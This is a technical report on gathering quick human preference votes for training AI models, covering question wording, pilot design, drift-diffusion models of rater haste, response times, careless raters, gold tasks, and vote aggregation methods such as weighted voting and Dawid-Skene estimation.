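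*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also used Chatbot Arena data but found that closely matched models did tie more often, with a median tie rate of 21.1% compared with 11.4% for model pairs in general. The overall rates are so far apart that the two studies may have counted ties differently. A developer who gets many ties should still check whether the prompts are too easy before assuming the question is at fault.

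The extra buttons also need clear meanings, so that a rater who thinks both images are excellent doesn't have to press the same button as one who doesn't understand the question. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators one option for equally good answers and another for pairs that were both bad or impossible to judge. Rapidata offers "Neither" and "Both", although one page of its documentation calls the addition an "Unsure" button.

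For a question of taste with 15 or more votes per pair, forced choice is usually enough, because votes on a pair with no real difference tend to split fairly evenly. An even split can also mean that half the raters strongly prefer each image, and only a tie option would distinguish the two cases. For a question with a right answer, allowing "Neither" is safer. If both images fail to match the description, forced choice still produces a winner, and training will push the model toward it.

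The same applies when people may lack the knowledge to answer. In a pilot for *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), participants chose between two directions for future research and could abstain if they lacked context or expertise. They abstained in 13 of 108 cases. Forcing a choice would have turned those 13 abstentions into votes.

### An image pair that fits and two long answers that don't

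Suppose the prompt is "A small blue book sitting on a large red book", and one of the two images has the red book on top. The prompt and the question "Which image matches the description better?" total 16 words, which take four seconds to read. People can see the mistake at a glance, without special knowledge. Reading two such comparisons takes eight of the 25 seconds, leaving 17 for looking and tapping.

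If the second image instead has the right arrangement but two books of equal size, the question still works. If one image gets the sizes wrong and the other gets the colors wrong, raters have to decide which mistake is worse, so the developer should ask about size and color separately. Rapidata also has a task in which raters tap the words of the prompt that an image gets wrong, which shows why the image failed.

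Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit from a landlord, and the developer wants to compare two 600-word answers. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes five minutes, or 12 full 25-second sessions. In one session, a rater could read 100 words, with no time left to choose. The 400-character limit won't prevent this mistake, because it applies to the context and not to the answers.

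The developer could ask narrower questions instead:

| What raters see | Question | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 words of each answer | Which opening is clearer? | Everything after the opening, including whether the advice is correct |
| One sentence from each answer and a one-line statement of the law | Which sentence agrees with the law? | Every other claim, and whether this one matters to the tenant |
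| Last sentence of each answer | Which sounds friendlier? | Accuracy and usefulness |
| Both answers as small page images | Which looks easier to read? | What the answers say |

The first two questions each take about 15 seconds of reading, so a session has time for only one of them. None of the four questions would reveal that an answer contradicts itself or leaves out the deadline for a claim. Summaries would not solve this, since a summary can omit the error that makes an answer bad.

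The votes on openings are still useful for training a model to write openings. Applying them to the full answers would be a mistake, because DPO would then raise the probability of the winner's remaining 570 words relative to the loser's, even though no rater had read that part of either answer.

Some text comparisons remain unreliable even when people have more time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on Prolific compared AI-written texts and agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, only 56.1% of the time. Questions about values may be harder still. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding an opinion. In their study, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A five-second vote on which answer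 is more harmful is therefore a poor basis for training.

Sound and video take a fixed time to play. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) used 30-second music clips to test automatic measures. Playing two of them takes a minute, so a developer would have to cut them to 10 seconds or less, and raters could not then judge how a piece develops. For video, Rapidata can require people to watch a set percentage before answering, which prevents premature votes but also takes up session time.

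### A pilot of 400 votes

A pilot can catch most wording problems for about $1.60 at Rapidata's starting price. Before launching it, the developer should answer a few of the comparisons on a phone, because if the person who wrote the question needs more than eight seconds, a stranger will too.

One workable design uses 30 pairs. Ten have an answer that the developer and a couple of colleagues all find obvious, and ten are ordinary pairs that show what typical results look like. Each of these 20 pairs gets ten votes. The last ten run with randomization turned off, with ten votes per pair in each left-right order.

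The obvious pairs are the best test of the question. If 10% of people tap at random and everyone else understands the task, about 95 of the 100 votes will be right. If fewer than about 80 are right, the developer should look at where the errors fall. Errors spread thinly over all ten pairs suggest inattention, which better screening can reduce. If most people get the same pair wrong, they are probably reading the question differently from the developer, who should rewrite it. If nearly every pair comes out backward, the question probably asks for the worse output, or someone has swapped the files.

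In the 200 votes with fixed order, each side should get about 100 taps, since every image appears equally often on the left and the right. More than 114 on one side would be unlikely by chance and would suggest that many raters favor that side. The developer needs this separate test because the vote records in Rapidata's documentation don't include which side each image appeared on.

Each ordinary pair has only ten votes, so a surprising result on one may be chance and is no reason to change the question. If the votes are close on almost all ten ordinary pairs but the obvious pairs come out right, the outputs may be too similar, and the developer should choose different pairs. Comparing results by language, at least for the largest groups, can show whether a translation has changed the question.

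After rewriting a question, the developer should run it on the same pairs and keep the old votes separate, since they were answers to a different question. The developer should use only the obvious pairs to decide which wording is better, because rewriting the question until the ordinary pairs come out as expected no longer measures what raters prefer.

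## How haste changes what raters choose

A pilot study can fix a badly worded question, but it can't give raters more time. Raters who hurry may tap at random, judge by whatever is easiest to see, or give an honest first impression that they would later revise. Random taps add noise, and judging by the same easily seen features adds systematic bias when many raters do it, but a first impression may not be a mistake.

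### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A rater starts out undecided and gathers evidence from moment to moment. Each bit of evidence is partly random, but on average it favors one option. The rater answers once the total reaches a boundary. After $t$ seconds, the total is:

$$E(t) = vt + B(t)$$

The drift, $v$, is the average rate at which evidence for the first option builds up. It is negative if the evidence favors the second option. $B(t)$ is random noise that averages zero. The rater picks the first option if the total reaches $a$, and the second if it reaches $-a$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the probability of picking the first option and the average time to decide:

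$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as $av$ grows. The decision time excludes the time a rater needs to perceive the pictures and tap the screen.

Suppose a developer asks raters which of the two pictures shows an intact bicycle, and the evidence favors the correct picture with a drift of 0.5. A careful rater with a boundary of 2 picks it 88% of the time and takes 3 seconds on average. A hurried rater with a boundary of 1 picks it only 73% of the time but takes 0.9 seconds on average. A majority vote among five hurried raters is also right about 88% of the time.

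The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of $2av$. Halving the boundary therefore halves the gap, here from 2 to 1. If everyone hurries equally, a reward model trained on the votes can still rank the outputs correctly, but it will understate how far apart they are. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether raters were hurried or nearly indifferent, because both make $av$ small.

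In this example, haste adds only random noise, because the evidence favors the intact bicycle from the start. With real pictures, people may notice the brightness before the merged wheel. A rater who answers that early could have a drift of −0.5, toward the wrong picture. With a boundary of 1, 27% of these raters pick the intact bicycle, and a majority of five is right 12% of the time. The basic model assumes a constant drift, so it can't predict when this will happen.

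### Response time as a signal

A rater's response time can show how strong a preference is. Suppose raters with a boundary of 2 judge two pairs, one with a drift of 1 and one with a drift of 2. The better output wins 98% of votes in the first pair and nearly 100% in the second, so fifteen votes on either pair will usually be unanimous. But raters take 1.9 seconds on average to decide the first pair and 1 second for the second.

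Li and colleagues estimate $v/a$ by counting each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average decision time. For the two pairs, the estimates are 0.5 and 1, a difference that the votes barely show.

The method was tested in simulations based on three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. In each simulation, a system had limited time to find one participant's favorite option. It made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. In a separate test on artificial data, the benefit was clearest for strong preferences.

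Training a reward model this way is harder, because most pairs have few votes and the model has to estimate the average time for each pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that tolerates errors in that estimate. With the boundary set to 1, it is:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $Y$ is the choice (+1 or −1), $T$ is the recorded decision time and $t$ is the estimated average time for the pair. Training adjusts $r$, the strength of the preference, starting from a rough estimate $\tilde r$ based on votes alone. If $\tilde r$ is correct, the terms containing $t$ cancel.

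Suppose the true strength is 0.5, which gives an average choice of 0.46 and an average time of 0.92. If the developer wrongly estimates the time as 0.8, dividing the average choice by that time gives a strength of 0.58. With a rough first estimate of 0.45, the new loss gives 0.51.

Sawarni and colleagues trained reward models on Pick-a-Pic images and got more accurate scores using votes and response times than using votes alone. However, they simulated both the votes and the times with the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes, and real raters are unlikely to follow it so closely.

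Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume less in *ResponseRank*. Because some people are faster than others, their method compares times only within one rater or a group of similar raters. It sorts each group's votes from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster votes larger score gaps. In simulations where each group worked at its own speed, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match standard training. An app session has three votes at most, so ranking one person's votes by speed would reveal little. Pooling many people gives longer rankings but mixes fast and slow raters again.

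Response times could also help measure the average preference when raters want different things. Suppose six in ten people moderately prefer image A, with a score gap of 2, and the other four strongly prefer image B, with a gap of 5. Image A gets 53% of the votes, but the average preference favors B by 0.8. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater votes only once.

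That would suit app votes well. The researchers tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the true average, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate from choices alone leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, so the practical gain was small.

Their proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which is doubtful for people waiting to get back to a game. The hurried rater in the bicycle example takes 0.9 seconds because their boundary is low. An analyst who assumes a boundary of 2 would attribute that speed to a drift of about 2.2, more than four times the true value. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

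None of these four studies used real response times from people comparing AI outputs, and Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet record them. Developers should record them, since doing so takes almost no effort, but giving fast votes extra weight in training would be premature.

### Careless answers and unpaid raters

A rater who taps without looking has a boundary of zero and picks each output half the time. If 20% of raters do this and the rest are right 90% of the time, 82% of all votes are right. A majority vote of fifteen raters is then wrong on only about one pair in 500. Random taps distort a soft label more, because it becomes 0.82 instead of 0.90 no matter how many people vote.

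Random votes can also disturb a ranking of closely matched models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracked three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50% (a rate of 60% becomes 59%) without favoring any model. One would expect shifts in both directions when many models have similar scores and few votes each.

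It is hard to tell how many quick answers are careless. In *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), people compared 84 pairs of label positions on maps, at about four seconds per pair. The researchers discarded 27% of participants for inconsistent answers. Some of them may have been tapping at random, but people with no strong opinion about map labels would also contradict themselves.

In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) paid 30 people to pick out telescope images that resembled a reference image. The gold tasks included a copy of the reference among the choices. Reviewers got 96.3% of these right when the choices varied widely, but 84.7% when the choices all looked alike and they spent an average of 7.4 seconds per page. Their wrong picks nearly always closely resembled the reference. Random taps would also have landed on dissimilar images, so these reviewers were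 probably paying attention and finding the choices hard. The drift-diffusion model predicts the same result, since similar images mean a low drift.

Speed on its own is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated suggestions averaged 55 seconds on correct and incorrect annotations alike. Slower work was associated with higher accuracy only after the researchers controlled for other factors. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds. Removing a fast annotator, who was a professional reader, changed the results no more than removing slower ones did.

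Unpaid raters don't necessarily take more care, even though, as Teikari points out, they have no money to gain from cheating. A game player gets to skip the ad whether the answers are right or wrong, while a paid rater who does poor work may lose future jobs. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited only Prolific workers with a perfect approval record, and they passed more than 97% of attention checks.

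White and Peek note that many astronomy projects have done well with unpaid volunteers, although they paid their own reviewers for ethical reasons. That success doesn't settle the question either, because people who volunteer to classify galaxies are usually interested in galaxies, while someone who opens Candy Crush may not be interested in comparing bicycles.

The closest evidence on app users is mixed. *TruEyes* found labels comparable in quality to those from traditional crowdsourcing, while Teikari's own test found Rapidata's votes less accurate than Prolific's. Neither result isolates the effect of payment, because the platforms and the people differed too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal write that no study describes the incentives of an average user of open voting sites such as Chatbot Arena. Developers should therefore assume that some app users tap carelessly, and use gold tasks to measure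 how many do.

### Judging by what is easy to see

Some careless answers follow a pattern. A rater who doesn't read the question "Which image matches the description better?" may tap the nicer picture, and if many raters do this, the results will be systematically biased. Hurried raters comparing text can take similar shortcuts, such as choosing the response that is longer, more confidently worded or more neatly formatted.

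Hosking and colleagues studied the effect of confident wording. They told chatbots to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of raters scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

The raters underreported factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Across all the answers, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. We can't tell from that correlation whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident, but the missed errors suggest that confidence misled at least some raters.

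In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, the same researchers looked at which errors lowered the overall quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Nearly all the raters passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably does not explain the result. Screening out inattentive raters would leave most of this bias in place, and a model trained on the votes could learn to sound confident.

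*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar habit among people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. They favored dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They had separate criteria but in practice merged them into a few overall impressions.

Neither study varied the time available, but *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) offers evidence that haste could make the problem worse. It timed raters on different parts of the same task. Judging the substance of an answer, such as its completeness and accuracy, generally took longer than judging its style and tone, so a rater with only a few seconds may judge only the style. Low ratings also took longer than high ones, perhaps because finding a fault takes more work than approving an answer.

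The order of the answers seems to matter less when people have enough time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped, and more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. In data for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same kind of pairs, chose it more than 60% of the time.

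In White and Peek's quick image comparisons, reviewers favored images close to the reference on the page, especially when the choices looked alike. The researchers suspect that people did this when no image seemed better than the others. Because the images appeared in random order, this position bias mostly added noise. The same should happen in an app that randomizes left and right, with the largest effect on nearly equal pairs.

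None of these studies isolated the effect of color or formatting, and none used votes that people cast instead of seeing an ad. The size of these biases in app votes is therefore unknown.

### What people notice with more time

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) provides the clearest test of viewing time. Visitors to a public website looked at images and said whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated. After the first five images, the site randomly limited the viewing time for each one to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. The main phase collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 people.

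After looking for one second, people correctly identified 72% of both the AI images and the real photographs. After five seconds, they correctly identified 77% of each. Accuracy on real photographs then leveled off, while accuracy on AI images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty. A one-second look therefore lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on AI images and about five on real photographs, compared with longer looks.

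Haste reduced accuracy much more for some images. Only 27% of people judged one AI image correctly after one second, compared with 70% after twenty. If fifteen people vote independently at those rates, the majority will be right 3% of the time after one second and 95% of the time after twenty. The researchers picked this image to illustrate the effect, so it is an extreme case.

They also report that the share of AI images on which people did worse than chance fell from 43% with one second of viewing to 17% with twenty. The first figure probably covers only the harder images, because it is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 72%. Even so, it suggests that brief viewing can produce shared mistakes as well as scattered ones.

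Extra time helped people most with objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on images with these flaws improved by 18% when people had unlimited time instead of one second, compared with 11% for flaws in anatomy or style. A bicycle wheel that has merged with the frame is the same kind of flaw as the guitar and the strap.

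This experiment tested whether people could spot AI images, not which images they preferred. The visitors had come to look for fakes, so they probably looked harder than people who want to get back to a game. The older benchmark *HYPE* (2019) used the same effect of viewing time to score image generators. It flashed images for 0.1 to 1 second and gave higher scores to generators whose images took people longer to tell from real ones.

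Haste has a similar effect on judgments of text, although no experiment here used time limits as short as an app's. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than people with too little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges chose which of two texts seemed human. The fastest quarter of judgments, made in under 10.6 seconds, split 51.6% to 48.4%, close to a coin flip. Slower readers leaned more clearly toward one kind of text. The judges set their own pace, so this result doesn't prove that reading longer changed their choices.

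Extra time stops helping once people have enough to do the task. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), some workers said 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, but raising the limit to 90 seconds improved accuracy only very slightly. Both limits are far longer than a 25-second app session, so the result gives developers little reason to trust quick votes on long answers.

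### When a quick reaction is the right measure

Sometimes a developer needs raters' first impressions. An advertiser choosing between two banners wants to know which one appeals to people before they scroll past. Raters who studied each banner for half a minute would be giving it more attention than viewers will. The same argument applies to thumbnails, icons and perhaps the opening second of a video. It is weaker for a picture that someone will hang on a wall, and it doesn't apply to judging whether an answer is true or an image matches its description.

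Slower methods can be less accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people evaluated outputs whose relative quality the researchers already knew. Comparing outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring them against an expert's checklist took 4.73, yet the comparisons recovered the known differences more accurately. Both times are much longer than an app session, so this is stronger evidence for simple comparisons than for five-second ones.

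More time also doesn't make people agree about open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to judge chatbot answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So disagreement among hurried raters is not good evidence that haste caused it.

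A developer could separate the effect of haste from raters' own preferences by randomly assigning people to see the same pairs either briefly or for longer. If hurried raters settle for less evidence, their votes should be closer to even but favor the same outputs. If clear winners change, the two groups are using different criteria. Close pairs will also switch winners by chance, so only large reversals across many pairs would be evidence of this. The developer would then have to decide which group's judgment better matches the way people will use the output.

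None of the studies described here ran this test on preferences for images or video, or on votes from mobile apps. A version for text would have to keep the answers the same and change only the reading time. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how well people find errors in AI answers, varied the length of the answers instead. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the study couldn't separate the effect of length on people's judgment from the effect of reading time.

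## Screening raters and combining their votes

Platforms limit careless voting by testing raters before and during the work and by combining several people's votes on each pair. Both methods reduce random noise, but neither removes a bias that most raters share.

### Qualification

Rapidata's example qualification test for a custom audience has eight gold tasks. In each, the rater sees two images and a prompt, such as "A yellow hand on a black stone", and picks the image that follows the prompt more accurately. Rapidata recommends using more than eight tasks in practice.

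If the platform admits only people who get all eight right, someone who taps at random has a 1 in 256 chance of passing. A rater who is right 91.6% of the time (the average for Rapidata's global audience in Teikari's test) has a 50% chance. Allowing one mistake would admit 86% of these raters and 3.5% of the random tappers. For simple questions the looser rule is probably better, since a few random votes do little harm and recruiting takes time.

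A wrong gold answer does far more damage. Suppose one of the eight pairs shows the two bicycles, and the developer mistakenly marks the bright picture with the merged wheel as more realistic. Half the applicants look at the bicycle and half tap the brighter picture. On the other seven pairs, both groups are right 95% of the time. If the platform allows no mistakes, 66% of the people who judge by brightness pass, but only 3.5% of the careful ones do. Of every 20 people admitted, 19 judge by brightness, whereas 19 would be careful if the right answer were marked. Rapidata warns developers about this reversal and tells them to check every gold answer by hand.

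In all eight pairs of Rapidata's own example, the correct image comes from Flux and the wrong one from Midjourney, so a rater who likes Flux's style could pass without reading the prompts. A developer can prevent this by making each model's image the correct one in some pairs.

While recruiting, Rapidata reports how many people have qualified, how many are still trying and how many it has dropped. If it drops most applicants, the developer should recheck the gold answers before concluding that the applicants are careless.

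Gold tasks are harder to find for preferences, because most preference questions have no right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold task should have a near-certain answer and look like the ordinary tasks around it. They find candidates by running an existing reward model on the unlabeled pairs and keeping those where it predicts the strongest preference. People can then check these candidates. The paper tested one such model on six datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

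The researchers also recruited 90 people on Prolific and compared these gold tasks with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". People who passed every check answered the ordinary questions more accurately than people who failed at least one, and this gap was larger with the gold tasks. This makes sense, because a careless rater can spot an explicit instruction, obey it and hurry through the rest.

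However, accuracy here meant agreement with the dataset's existing labels, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would have counted as inaccurate. Choosing gold tasks with a reward model has a similar drawback, since it favors raters whose preferences match those the model has learned.

### Hidden gold tasks and waiting times

People who qualify may later stop paying attention, so, according to Teikari, Rapidata keeps mixing gold tasks into the ordinary ones. In the 2024 study of image generators, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen used gold tasks with obvious answers, and people who failed them could be reviewed or disqualified.

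Each hidden gold task takes the place of a useful vote. In that study's caption sessions, gold tasks took up half of all answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few dozen to a hundred gold tasks, which suits an annotator who works for hours. The median rater in Teikari's test gave three answers, so an app platform has to assess each rater over many sessions. After ten gold tasks, the measured accuracy of someone who is right 90% of the time still has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. That is usually enough to distinguish this rater from someone tapping at random, but not from someone who is right 80% of the time.

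The 2024 study made people who answered too fast wait five seconds, which removed the reward for rushing. Someone who tapped after half a second and then waited, three times in a row, would need 16.5 seconds, while a normal session took 12.5 on average. But the wait doesn't make anyone look at the pictures, and it delays people who answer an easy pair quickly and correctly.

### Reliability scores

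Rapidata summarizes a rater's results on gold tasks in a reliability score called userScore. According to Rapidata's *Interpreting the Results*, the score runs from 0 to 1 and depends strongly on accuracy but also on task difficulty. Developers receive the rater's current score with every vote.

Teikari adds that the score corrects for chance. With two options, a random tapper is right half the time, so a natural correction gives that person 0 and a perfect rater 1. A rater with score $s$ would then be right with probability:

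$$a = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

This is an inference, because Rapidata doesn't publish its formula, but it exactly reproduces a confidence figure in the company's documentation (the calculation is under early stopping below). If it's right, a score of 0.3 means 65% accuracy and a score of 0.85 means 92.5%.

The scores in Rapidata's examples vary a lot. Three people who judged a pair of book pictures in an older example scored between 0.36 and 0.45, which implies about 70% accuracy. Three who judged a similar pair in the current documentation scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which implies about 93%. A score reflects only the skills that the gold tasks test. Someone who counts ducks accurately may not have tastes that represent the public's.

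### Majority votes

The simplest way to combine votes is to pick the option with the most. Suppose each rater is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ people vote, where $n$ is odd. The majority is right if at least $(n+1)/2$ of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the $n$ raters are right. With three raters who are each right 90% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two in 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

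The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every question and that raters' errors are independent. Teikari's test is a rare chance to check how well those assumptions hold for votes collected through apps.

### Rapidata's test against Prolific

Each of the 300 questions in Teikari's August 2026 test had a short line of text and two images, and people picked the image that matched the text. Some questions tested simple object recognition. Others required a careful look, for example to count objects, notice that one was missing, or check an object's position or color.

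On Prolific, each person answered 20 questions in a web app that Teikari's team built, and each question received ten answers. On Rapidata, the unfiltered global audience gave 50 answers per question. To compare accuracy per answer, Teikari cut the Rapidata sample to ten answers per question.

| | Rapidata | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,103 | 150 |
| Answers | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy per answer | 91.6% | 98.0% |
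| Time from first answer to last | About 2 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | $4 | $76 |
| Cost per 1,000 labels, at least 99.5% right | $28 | $228 |
| Cost per 1,000 labels, at least 99.9% right | $44 | $380 |
| Votes per question before all 300 were right | 23 | 7 |

Prolific's raters made about a quarter as many mistakes as Rapidata's. If every mistake came from random tapping, 17% of the answers on Rapidata and 4% on Prolific would have been random. The true shares are probably lower, because attentive people also sometimes miscount the ducks.

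Teikari concludes that Rapidata delivers the same final quality at an eighth of the cost and 70 times faster. The cost comparison follows from the table. The speed comparison depends heavily on Prolific's slowest participants, because Teikari divided Prolific's 3,000 answers by the full 66 minutes. Since 95% of those answers arrived in the first ten minutes, Rapidata would have been about 11 times faster for a developer who didn't need the rest. But Teikari estimates that setup takes about 16 hours of engineering for Prolific and a single software request for Rapidata.

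The next table compares Rapidata's results with the majority formula at $p = 0.916$. The reported figures for seven and eleven votes come from dividing the label prices by the price of a vote.

| Votes per question | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 99.5% | Better than one Prolific answer (98.0%) |
| 7 | 99.86% | At least 99.5% |
| 9 | 99.96% | 99.9% |
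| 11 | 99.99% | At least 99.9% |
| 23 | Over 99.9999% | All 300 right |

The formula works well for small numbers of votes but underestimates how many it takes to eliminate the last few errors. It predicts an 89% chance of getting all 300 questions right with nine votes per question, but on Rapidata that took 23 votes per question.

Hard questions can explain the difference. If people get 298 of the questions right 91.7% of the time and the other two right only 70% of the time, the overall accuracy is still 91.6%. But a majority of nine gets each hard question wrong 10% of the time, and a majority of 23 still does 2% of the time. For a question of average difficulty, the risk with 23 votes is less than one in ten million. Errors therefore cluster on a few questions where extra votes reduce the error slowly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many votes the hardest pairs need.

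This example may also explain an inconsistency in Teikari's article. Teikari writes that nine votes give 99.9% accuracy, but the price of $44 per 1,000 labels implies eleven votes. In the example, nine votes give 99.898%, which rounds to 99.9% but falls just short of it. Teikari may have rounded the figure in the text but required at least 99.9% when calculating the price.

Rapidata ran this test on its own product, and the questions suited majority voting. When Teikari counted all the votes, neither crowd's majority had chosen the wrong image on any question, so the set had no questions that misled most people, as one with an attractive but wrong picture might. Since every question had a factual answer, the test measured attention rather than taste. It supports using quick votes to check whether an image shows three ducks, but doesn't show whether Rapidata's raters would prefer the same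 pictures as Prolific's.

### Weighted votes

A developer can also give reliable raters more influence. For each pair, Rapidata reports both the option with the most votes and the option whose voters have the highest combined reliability score. These two winners can differ when the vote is close. The older *Interpreting the Results* page defines "winner" by reliability scores, while the current documentation defines it by the raw vote count, with the weighted winner reported separately. Developers who combine old and new results should therefore recalculate the winners from the votes.

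Adding up scores is simple, but it gives very reliable raters too little weight. If a question has a right answer, both options are equally likely beforehand and raters err independently, the correct method is to multiply odds. A rater who is right with probability $a$ multiplies the odds of the chosen option by $a/(1-a)$. If $a = (1+s)/2$, that factor is:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

Suppose three raters with scores of 0.3 choose image A and one with a score of 0.8486 chooses image B. Image A wins the raw count by 3 to 1 and the summed scores by 0.90 to 0.85. But each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is right by 1.86, so the three together multiply them by 6.4, while the single vote for B multiplies the odds that B is right by 12.2. Image B therefore has a 66% chance of being the right answer.

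Multiplying odds depends on accurate scores, and a score based on a handful of gold tasks can be far off. Summing scores is less efficient but less sensitive to a rater whose score is too high by luck. For questions as easy as Teikari's, buying a few more votes is simpler than choosing between the two rules.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

Raters' reliability can also be estimated from their votes alone. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data in which raters can choose A, B or a tie.

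Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$. For example, a rater who dislikes committing to a choice has high probabilities in the tie column. $\pi_t$ is the share of pairs whose true answer is $t$.

The calculation can start from each pair's vote shares and then alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current estimates of the raters to work out the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that $t$ is the true answer for pair $i$, where $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote on that pair:

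$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The second step uses those probabilities to estimate the raters again, with sums over the pairs that each rater judged:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\, \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{it}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = k]$ is 1 if the rater answered $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the total number of pairs.

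Suppose there are no ties, and A and B are equally likely to be better before any votes are counted. Two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. These votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is. The first step therefore gives B a probability of 80%. The second step counts the third rater as mostly right on this pair and the other two as mostly wrong. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, although they may not reach the best solution.

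Huang and colleagues give each rater a single reliability score by averaging the diagonal entries of the matrix, which are the probabilities of a correct answer. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes this as the conventional way to rate annotators with Dawid-Skene.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 text comparisons by 227 annotators. Simple pooling produced ties for 12% of the pairs, and Dawid-Skene for 29%. The researchers left the ties out of training and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. With DPO, this raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test, from 43.7% to 46.6%. But the win rate of a Qwen2.5 model trained on the same data fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

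The method needs many votes from each person. The annotators with the lowest scores in MultiPref had mostly labeled very few pairs, so their scores were unstable. The problem is worse in apps. Even with only two options, each person's confusion matrix has two unknowns. For the 5,103 people in Teikari's test, that would mean estimating over 10,000 unknowns from 15,000 votes, compared with 300 unknowns from 3,000 votes for the 150 people on Prolific.

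The vote records in Rapidata's documentation also have no rater ID, so a developer can't tell which votes came from the same person. Rapidata could run the method on its own records, since it tracks people across sessions.

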